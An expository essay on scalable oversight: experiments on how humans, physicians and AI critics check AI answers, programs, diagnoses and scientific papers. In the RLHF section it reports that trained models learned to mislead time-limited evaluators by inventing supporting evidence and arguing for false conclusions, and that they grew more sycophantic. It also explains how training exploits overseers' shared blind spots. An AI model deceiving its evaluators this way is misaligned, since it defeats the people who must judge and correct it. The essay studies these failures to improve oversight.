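# How human experts can check AI systems that know more than they do in science and other expert fields

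## The problem: too little time, knowledge and breadth to check the AI's work

Scalable oversight means the methods people can use to supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task being supervised. The overseer is the person who must accept, reject or rate the work. The generator is the AI system that produced the work, which may be an answer, a proof, a data analysis or a whole scientific paper. The ground truth is the correct answer, which researchers know and hide from the overseer in an experiment, but which nobody has in ordinary use. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments he had worked on at OpenAI, Leike (2024) therefore framed the problem as yes-or-no classification without access to the labels.

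*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) first stated the problem, as one of too little time. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. If they instead reward it for something quicker to check, such as having no dirt visible on the floor, a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug scores well. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to keep working after the systems pass human level. This problem is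 harder than the robot's because the overseer may be unable to see what is wrong even with unlimited time, while a few hours of inspection would have exposed the mess under the rug.

### Three shortages

Suppose an AI system writes a paper that combines genetics, statistics and clinical medicine. It analyzes the DNA and health records of 400,000 people and concludes that carriers of a certain gene variant have twice the usual risk of heart failure when they take a common cancer drug. It recommends that hospitals test for the variant before prescribing the drug. A journal, and later a hospital, must decide whether to believe the finding.

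The overseer may lack time. Suppose the code for an AI's analysis drops every patient who died within a month of the first dose. A biostatistician with three free weeks could discover this by rerunning the analysis, but a journal referee has only an afternoon.

She may also lack the knowledge to check the work. The manuscript explains why the variant damages the heart, but it relies on a pattern that the generator picked up from a vast number of protein sequences. A cardiologist could study it for a year and be no closer to a judgement, and geneticists might do no better. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute about handing AI safety research to AI systems, predicts that some future results will depend on arguments like this. These arguments would use concepts that people do not have, or rules of thumb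 that a system learned from more data than anyone could read.

Or she may lack breadth. The geneticist knows that the variant is much more common in one ancestry group. The cardiologist knows that the hospitals that treat most of that group prescribe higher doses of the drug. The statistician knows neither fact, and so sees nothing wrong with a model that has no term for ancestry or dose. Each of them can approve the part they understand, and the paper can still be wrong, because the higher doses may account for the extra heart failure.

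*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) distinguishes a lack of time from a lack of knowledge. Sometimes the information an evaluator needs is available in principle, but the research required is not feasible in practice. On other tasks, people give poor feedback even with perfect information and extended time. These problems need different remedies. A tool that directs the referee to the right forty lines of code saves her three weeks, but an overseer who would not recognise the error even when looking at it needs someone to turn the question into one she can answer. For a lack of breadth, the obvious remedy is more people and a rule for combining their verdicts, which has to catch errors that fall between their specialties.

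Real cases combine the three problems, and solving one can bring back another. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts by assuming that good techniques let people judge any given action of a very capable system. Applying those techniques to every action in training, let alone in deployment, would still cost too much. The increasingly common solution is to delegate most of the judging to cheaper AI systems, which are less accurate than the expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge.

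### A verdict as a reward and as a decision

The journal uses an overseer's verdict to decide about a single paper, while an AI company uses thousands of verdicts to train the next generator, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the generator until its outputs get high predicted ratings.

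A referee's random mistakes let some bad papers into a journal, but when her ratings are used to train an AI, those mistakes largely average out over many ratings. Systematic mistakes do not, so if referees reliably trust a paper more when it has a long section on robustness checks, the AI will learn to write such sections whether or not the checks are sound.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They distinguished whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is, and how it scores on the training reward, an automatic imitation of that person's judgment. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. For the story questions,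 one version of the training reward was based on the preferences of ordinary users of a public chatbot-comparison site. After training on it, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more often correct. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of the model's wrong answers, up from 46.7% before this training. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

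In the programming task, evaluators' false acceptances rose by 18.3 points. I would be wrong to lean on that figure as heavily, since

 the researchers built the programming reward to copy the evaluators' light testing habits. Evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the reward went to any program that passed the two simplest tests. The story result is the more telling one because nobody designed its reward to have a hole in it. Later work points the same way. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF brought the share of responses with a perfect rating above 80%, and in a simulated marketplace it also brought more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that some kinds of flattery grow stronger after such training, possibly because raters favour responses that agree with them.

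Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, put the difficulty in a form that helps explain these results. Treat the human as a function H that takes a question x and returns an answer, with some randomness. One might hope that H is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ:

Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

A referee's error rate, ε, depends on μ, the distribution of papers she reviews. She may misjudge only 1% of the papers that human scientists send her, but training can shift an AI generator towards writing mostly the kinds of papers she misjudges. Her record with human authors is then a poor guide to how well she will judge the generator's papers. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to optimisation pressure, where training on human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

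The damage then carries over to the second use, the decision about a single paper. Suppose 20 of 100 papers are wrong and referees accept 80% of the sound ones. If they accept wrong papers at the 46.7% rate that Wen and colleagues measured before training, about 9 of the 73 papers they accept are wrong. At the 70.2% rate measured after training, about 14 of 78 are wrong. These rates come from quiz answers, so the example is not a forecast about journals. A referee can also create some of this pressure without any training, by sending a paper back until she can find no more faults. Any faults left in the version she accepts are ones she cannot find.

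### When checking is easier than producing

Leike writes that the proposed methods for supervising more able systems share the assumption that evaluation is easier than generation. If judging work took as much skill as doing it, supervising such systems would be hopeless.

For some tasks, checking an answer is plainly easier than finding it. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Those 27 short checks are enough, however the solver arrived at the grid. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* uses Sudoku as a first example of tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea, which Inference Review's *When Existence Is Inefficient* explains. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient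 method can check a proposed solution, and P is the class for which an efficient method can find one. Whether the two classes are the same is still an open question, though most people's experience suggests that finding is harder. But a problem belongs to NP only if it has an efficient check, so the theory gives no assurance that a claim about genes and heart failure has one.

The paper's conclusion depends partly on the claim that the analysis adjusted for age, which the statistician can confirm by reading a few lines of code. It also depends on the claim that the analysis missed no confounder, meaning a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so links them even if one does not produce the other. Ancestry is a confounder here, because it affects both who carries the variant and which hospital treats them. There is no complete list of possible confounders to check.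 Examining and clearing fifty factors would not establish the claim, because a single overlooked confounder would refute it. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* points out the same asymmetry in computer security, where observation can show that a system is insecure but never that an arbitrary system is secure.

There are two partial solutions to this problem. The first is to have another reviewer look for the flaw. If a second AI system names ancestry as a confounder, the statistician can add it to the model, rerun the analysis and see whether the doubled risk shrinks. A specific criticism is often easy to check, even when it is hard to confirm that an analysis has no flaws. But even after several correct criticisms, she cannot tell whether any flaws remain, and she cannot adjust for a drug dose that the hospitals never recorded.

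The other way is to refuse any work that is hard to check and ask for a clearer version. This is reasonable for a task with many acceptable solutions. For example, no general procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, but someone who only wants a program that stops can discard every candidate except those that obviously do. This approach works less well for scientific questions. The variant either raises the risk or it does not, and if the only good evidence is an awkward analysis of messy records, an overseer who insists on something simpler will reject a true finding.

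The checker's advantage also seems to shrink as the AI generating the answers improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studied how well AI systems check answers on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, using 14 open-source models and GPT-4o. Mistakes by weaker generators were easier to detect than mistakes by stronger ones, and models that were better at solving the problems were generally better at checking answers to them. The pattern may not hold for human checkers. If it does, checking gets harder just as the AI's work moves beyond what they could have produced themselves.

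### Sandwiching

To test an oversight method, researchers need cases where the overseer lacks the expertise to judge the AI's work but someone else knows the answer. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the AI knows more about the task than its overseers but less than a group of experts. The overseers try to reach the experts' standard with whatever help the method allows. Cotra suggested, for instance, having people who cannot program supervise a model that writes code, or people who speak only one language supervise a model that translates it into another.

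Bowman and colleagues developed the proposal into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts use the AI, question it and adjust their approach until they are convinced that it performs well. They are not allowed to consult the experts or anything the experts have written. In a medical version, people with no clinical training would try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or reading a medical journal. The experts judge how well the non-experts did only after this loop ends. The outer loop repeats the whole process with improved methods. The aim is a method that people can trust on the first attempt, with no expert to correct them afterwards.

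Their own trial was simpler. It used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. The two tasks happen to reproduce two of the three shortages. In one, participants answered exam questions from specialised subjects they knew too little about. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. People working with the model did better than either the model or the people alone. Neither task tested breadth. The heart-failure paper would be a better test of that, with one geneticist as overseer and a panel from all three fields spending several months establishing what is wrong with the paper.

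The sandwiching design requires participants who are less capable than the AI at the task, so the team left out two of its ten participants for doing too well without help. One seemed unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Excluding them made it harder to see cases where the AI's help was useless. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which encouraged them to explore different strategies. But it removed one of the main difficulties of real oversight, which is knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use.

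Such an experiment requires ground truth, which is missing in the cases where oversight is needed. A hospital that already had a reliable answer about the gene variant would not need to judge the paper. Leike therefore expects sandwiching to stop scaling, because at some point there will be no better-qualified humans left to hire. Cotra hoped that most of the development could happen before then. If the same tools worked in several fields and for overseers at several levels of ability, she saw no particular reason for them to fail once the AI moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. That is reasonable for a small step in ability, but less so if the AI's training has taught it where overseers go wrong.

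Researchers have some substitutes for the missing experts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists solved after the AI's training data ends, so that the answer exists but the AI has not seen it. Leike favours planting a flaw in a piece of work, because the damaged copy is probably worse than the original, however good the original was. He adds that natural-looking flaws are hard to make, which can matter a lot. Wen and colleagues found that a method that had identified deliberately planted flaws in programs almost perfectly did no better than chance on misleading outputs that had emerged from ordinary training.

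## What experts and laypeople achieve when they check AI answers themselves

The simplest way to oversee an AI system is to read its answer, question the system about anything doubtful and then decide. The natural baseline for this method is deference, which means accepting the AI's answer without testing it because the AI is usually right. Someone who defers to a model that is right 75% of the time will, without any effort, also be right 75% of the time.

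Checking beats deference only if the overseer corrects more errors than she introduces. Take questions with two possible answers. Let m be the model's accuracy, s the share of its wrong answers that she rejects, and r the share of its right answers that she rejects. Her accuracy is then

m(1 − r) + (1 − m)s,

which is higher than m only if s/r is greater than m/(1 − m). With a model that is right 60% of the time, she has to reject its wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which she rejects its right ones. At 75% the required ratio is 3, and at 95% it is 19. An overseer whose skill stays the same can therefore help with a weak model and do harm with a strong one.

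### Talking to the model

Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching trial seemed to show that conversation alone is enough. The assistant was a language model from the AI company Anthropic, small by current standards. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, and the other used questions about stories from a dataset called QuALITY. All the questions had four options. After exclusions, each task had four participants, who each answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

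| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants worked hard for these scores, averaging about 11 turns per conversation on the exam questions. They asked the model for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer, so that a confident wrong answer would not sway them early. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between, to check whether its answers were consistent. They came to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

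The participants' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. On the exam questions, their confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. When the four participants' weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. The two people the team excluded had scored 84% and 89% without the model, more than the average participant scored with it.

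Bowman and colleagues thought the cross-examination had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and suggested instead that the exam scores came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

A participant could gain about 18 points without any skill at checking the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to a share k of the exam questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Her unaided score of 57.2% then means that k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k is about 0.43. If she keeps the answers she knows and copies the model on the other 57% of questions, where it is right 57.2% of the time, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The real participants scored 75.4%. This calculation relies on the generous assumption that the model does as well on questions she finds hard as on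 those she finds easy.

The transcripts fit this account. Participants who got an exam question right had taken 4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. They did best when they did not consult the model at all, and each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. The pattern held in a replication with a stronger model. People probably talked longer about harder questions, so this does not show that questioning the model did harm. But if cross-examination had produced the gain, we would expect some sign of it in the long conversations.

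Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on the story questions, and I think the original result holds up better here. Participants had no time to read the whole story, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on, but they did have the text. Some asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story. Others searched the story for a distinctive term from the model's reply, such as "radium gun". These were real checks, and participants could make them because they had the evidence in front of them and only needed the model's help to find it.

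Laypeople can now add little on exam questions of this kind. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). At that accuracy, an overseer helps only if they are at least nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

### Overseers with no knowledge of their own

Testing whether overseers can check answers without prior knowledge requires questions they cannot answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the same paper, describes two such experiments. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar.

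In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each received four questions and could chat with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, had got exactly three of the four right. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and gave them the questioning strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. Each participant first guessed an answer and put a probability on it, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and gave a final probability. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question.

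Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. The model alone was right 75% of the time. That 4-point gap is statistically significant, and participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

Participants lost more by rejecting the model's right answers than they gained by correcting its wrong ones. Across the 192 participants, the model had got 192 questions wrong and 576 right. Participants ended with the right answer on 72 of the questions it got wrong, but their overall score of 71% implies that they also rejected about 100 of its right answers. They therefore rejected 38% of wrong answers and roughly 18% of right ones, a ratio of about 2. They needed a ratio of 3 to match the model's score, because it was right three times as often as it was wrong. If the model had been right only 60% of the time, the same two rates would have given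 participants 64%, and the experiment would have looked like a success for human oversight.

Participants were less skilled than the 72 corrections suggest. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In four more, the participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and in another six, the participant had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40 or so, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions will not work on a model that is consistently wrong or one that deceives competently.

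Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, which amounts to a single round of debate. They finished at 73%, against 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. Reading the arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong, but it also made people move less towards the model's answer in general. Since that answer was usually right, their final probabilities were somewhat less accurate than the other group's.

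The researchers also tried to get the model to reproduce the participants' skill. They gave it a transcript from each participant, told it to imitate that person's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 new questions where its normal score was 75%. The best transcript raised the score to 84.9%. It came from someone who held very long conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that these mainly gave the model more steps in which to correct itself, which would mean that the person had found a good way to prompt the model rather than to judge it.

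### Twenty minutes of research

Study 2 was a more demanding test than Study 1, which recruited people for a short online task and gave them no outside sources. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question. For every question, they gave a first probability, read a written answer from GPT-4 that argued for the option it had chosen, and gave a second probability. This setup, in which one AI picks an answer and argues for it to the judge, is called open consultancy. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without any AI tools, and gave a third probability.

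Half of the participants also received a list of six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. For each answer that GPT-4 had got wrong, a specialist judged which questions on the list might lead a layperson towards the truth. On average, the specialist chose only 39% of them.

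More worryingly, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. One participant, who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer, wrote, "I really could have answered that the answer is 100% A."

Two related biases could produce this result. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result mainly to confirmation bias. Participants seem to have treated support for any part of GPT-4's answer, or just the lack of a contradiction, as support for its conclusion.

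A person can reasonably gain confidence in an answer that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a participant starts out 75% confident, and her research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%. This will happen in four out of five cases where the answer is wrong. In the fifth, she finds the contradiction and her confidence falls to zero, so her average confidence across all the wrong answers should be about 63%, down from 75%. For people who weigh their evidence correctly, research lowers confidence in wrong answers on average. In Study 2, research raised average confidence in wrong answers, so the participants must have overrated either what they found or their chances of finding a contradiction if there was one.

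The participants' research helped somewhat, since their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose less when it was wrong than when it was right. The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer, but they too became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

A small comparison group suggests that seeing the AI's answer first is part of the problem. Ten people researched the same questions without any AI help and were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, against 4 to 6 in the groups that saw GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. This is weak evidence, because the group was so small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, it is what we would expect if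 GPT-4's answer pulled both strong and weak participants towards its own score of 75%.

If so, an overseer who works out her own answer before seeing the AI's is more valuable than her accuracy suggests, because the two answers can be compared. If a person is right 73% of the time, a model is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 62% of two-option questions, and their shared answer will be right 89% of the time. The other 38% need more work. In practice, 89% is too optimistic, because some questions are hard for everybody and so mistakes overlap. Participants in Study 1 recorded a guess before they talked to the model, but they had done no research, and their guesses were barely better than chance. Earlier experiments by Bansal and others, which Bowman and colleagues cite, also support answering first. People did worse with an AI when it showed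 them its answer and reasons before they had tried the problem themselves, and simple explanations made them trust it too much.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whose review Recchia and colleagues summarise, also found that the result depends on who is better at the task. In their pooled results from 106 experiments, people working with an AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but usually did better than either alone when the people were better. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had done better than open consultancy. They caution that they tried only simple methods and lay judges.

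### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

Nobody had trained the models in those experiments to convince the people checking them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training did make the models better at convincing evaluators, and by the end the evaluators' checks were of very little use.

For the story questions, the evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide between two answers. Their error rate was 40.8% before the model's training and 48.2% after it. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. In a second version, the researchers based the training reward on judgements by people who had worked without a time limit. The evaluators' error rate still rose, from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

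Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They could run each program and write their own tests, and they earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence. Their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In both tasks, evaluators also became more likely to approve wrong answers with high confidence.

The programming task helps explain why such training works so well against people. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the evaluators had agreed only because both could partly tell whether the program was correct, and their mistakes were independent, their verdicts would have had a correlation of about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Most of their agreement must have come from something else they shared, probably the habit of trying a few simple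 tests. A program that passes those tests gets past nearly everyone, and a model can easily be trained to write one. Because evaluators of the same kind tend to miss the same errors, a second one adds less assurance than her agreement suggests.

### Experts under time limits

These three teams studied about 350 people in total who judged AI answers, and nearly all were laypeople or students. Specialists should reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones than they did. Few experiments have tested specialists as overseers, so part of the evidence has to come from a related task, in which experts check other experts' work.

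Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, from mathematics to classics, that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote to test AI models. Each question came with an official answer and a written explanation. The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields. Phan and colleagues wanted them mainly to check that each question was clear, original and difficult enough, and did not expect them to verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

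Before the release, the organisers asked expert reviewers from leading American research universities to audit samples of the questions, and the question writers could reply to objections. The first audit of 200 questions found several common kinds of faulty question, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions. In a second audit of 200, the experts still disagreed with the official answer about 15.4% of the time.

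The way the organisers chose questions probably made this worse. They accepted a question only if the leading models of the time failed it, and a model also counted as failing if it gave the true answer to a question whose official answer was wrong. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and the models had failed all of those, they would have made up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. Reviewers then had about five minutes per question to check a set in which mistakes were several times more common than in the original submissions.

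Biology, chemistry and medicine were harder still. After the research lab FutureHouse audited answers in chemistry and biology, the organisers reviewed those subjects and health themselves, and found disagreement on about 18% of questions. The figure rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissented, an approach they describe as close to FutureHouse's. So more than a quarter of the questions with at least one objection were no longer disputed after the author had replied and other experts had looked at them. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some official answers also rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which an outsider can hardly check from the literature.

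These disputes matter more as models improve. In early 2025 the best model that Phan and colleagues tested on the full exam scored 8.0%, so almost every mismatch between its answers and the official ones was the model's error. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. If all of the disputed 15.4% of official answers were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score only about 85%. As models approach that score, a larger share of the mismatches may come from errors in the exam, and an expert needs more than five minutes to find out which ones do. Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version of the exam, to add corrections and new questions.

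### Physicians who oversee an AI's diagnosis

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, put experts in charge of an AI's work in their own field. Google's system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text message but does not give any personal diagnosis or advice. It then writes a clinical note for a physician, with the patient's history, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician reads the note alongside the full transcript, makes any changes, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

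In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. The overseers were 20 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience. They also oversaw notes on the same scenarios from two groups of human clinicians who worked under the same rules, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The overseers did not know who or what had written each note. Another 19 physicians then rated the notes before and after editing.

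The overseers accepted g-AMIE's draft message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of scenarios. They edited often, and across all three groups they felt that about 40% of the sections needed a change likely to matter clinically. But the raters judged that the overseers' edits to g-AMIE's notes improved the quality of the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians' notes and in 10 for the notes by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

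This looks like the same effect as in Study 1, where people improved weak answers but made strong ones worse. An automatic grader marked g-AMIE's first diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other group, so the same overseers had less to correct in g-AMIE's work.

I would not conclude from this that experienced physicians replaced 13 good diagnoses with bad ones. g-AMIE's notes were long, and many edits shortened them, for example by cutting the reasons for the diagnosis. An overseer may see that as tidying up, while a rater marks the note down for it. The scenarios were not set in a real clinic, so overseers and raters may also have had different readers in mind. Some overseers complained that they could not contact the patient themselves, as they would in practice. The raters could also be wrong, even though they had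 the correct diagnosis.

The physicians did consistently correct g-AMIE's mistakes about details of the interview, which it made about as often as the human clinicians did. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely than it should have. The physicians had the transcript right next to the note, much as Bowman's participants had the story next to the answer. Judging whether a diagnosis follows from a correctly recorded history is harder, and no document on the screen could settle it.

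Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. But they found it tiring to review and edit the notes, and they spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's notes than on those of the human clinicians.

The physician remains accountable for the decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave those people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it. To learn whether the physicians had those means, the researchers would need to know how many wrong diagnoses the physicians catch and how many right ones they change to wrong ones. The researchers could measure this by planting wrong diagnoses in otherwise normal notes, at a rate known only to them, and giving the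 physicians as much time as a working clinic would allow.

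## AI critics that search scientific work for errors

A critic is an AI system that searches work for errors and reports them to the overseer. A good report identifies an error and its location, so the overseer can check one claim instead of the whole work. For the heart-failure paper, a critic might report that line 212 of the analysis code drops every patient who died in the first month, and a referee could confirm this in two minutes.

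The overseer then has to decide whether the fault matters. If only three patients died that early, the conclusion probably stands. If several hundred did, and most of them carried the variant, the paper may be badly wrong about the size of the risk. A critic does most of the searching for her, but she still has to make this judgement, which can require expertise.

### Critics for summaries and code

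In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the idea at OpenAI on short summaries of stories and articles. Paid reviewers found about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they could see a model's criticisms. With this help, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

The same researchers trained each model both to judge whether a summary had a flaw and to describe the flaw. They hoped that in larger models the ability to describe flaws would catch up with the ability to detect them, but they found no clear trend. A model may therefore be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to describe what is wrong, which leaves the overseer with nothing to check, so she can only defer to the model or ignore it.

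*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the program. Contractors added a subtle bug to a program, recorded the change, and tried to make an existing critic miss the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several AI critiques of the altered program, and their ratings supplied the reward for training. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, raters preferred AI critiques to the contractors' critiques 63% of the time.

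The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not programs. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw the report lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique did so for 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. About three quarters of those reports were either wrong or too minor to change the rating much.

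Two quantities describe this weakness. Recall is the share of real faults that a critic reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real faults. McAleese and colleagues could trade one for the other. Their system wrote 28 candidate critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which list more of the real bugs but also more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors improved on this trade-off by starting from CriticGPT's comments and deleting the ones they didn't believe. They found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

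If an AI critic reports errors that don't exist, the human overseer may reject correct answers. These false reports do more harm as the AI being checked improves, because more of its answers are correct and there are fewer real errors to catch. Some designs therefore have a separate AI system check each reported error before a person sees it.

### How scientists rated AI reviewers

Few claims in a scientific paper are as easy to test as a reported bug, which a contractor can check by running the program. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested AI critics on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. For each paper, they had the manuscript from before peer review and up to three of the journal's official reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the same manuscript.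 The AI reviewers could read the supplementary files, run the code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Each could list at most five criticisms.

Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers close to the scientists' own specialties. They first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, and for those that scored at least 1, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism fully positive if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence. Each scientist also picked the best and worst human reviewer of the paper.

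| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human, 60.0% against 48.2%, is statistically significant. The other two AI reviewers were about level with that person. Between 14% and 18% of each AI reviewer's criticisms were incorrect, compared with about 8% of the top-rated human's, but the AI reviewers offset this by raising points that mattered more.

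The fully positive rate measures the average quality of a review's criticisms and ignores the review's length. The top-rated humans wrote much longer reviews and made 544 fully positive criticisms, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2. These totals count a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. The humans also had room for small points, which lower the average, while GPT-5.2 was told to report only significant issues, and at most five.

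Kim and colleagues think the limit of five criticisms handicapped the AI reviewers, and a later test offers some support for this view. When they let a newer model, GPT-5.4, list up to 15 criticisms, it raised 42% of the human criticisms that experts had rated fully positive, up from 27% with the limit of five. More than 93% of its own criticisms were still rated fully positive. Longer lists had led to more false reports from CriticGPT but apparently did not do so here, although an AI system did the grading.

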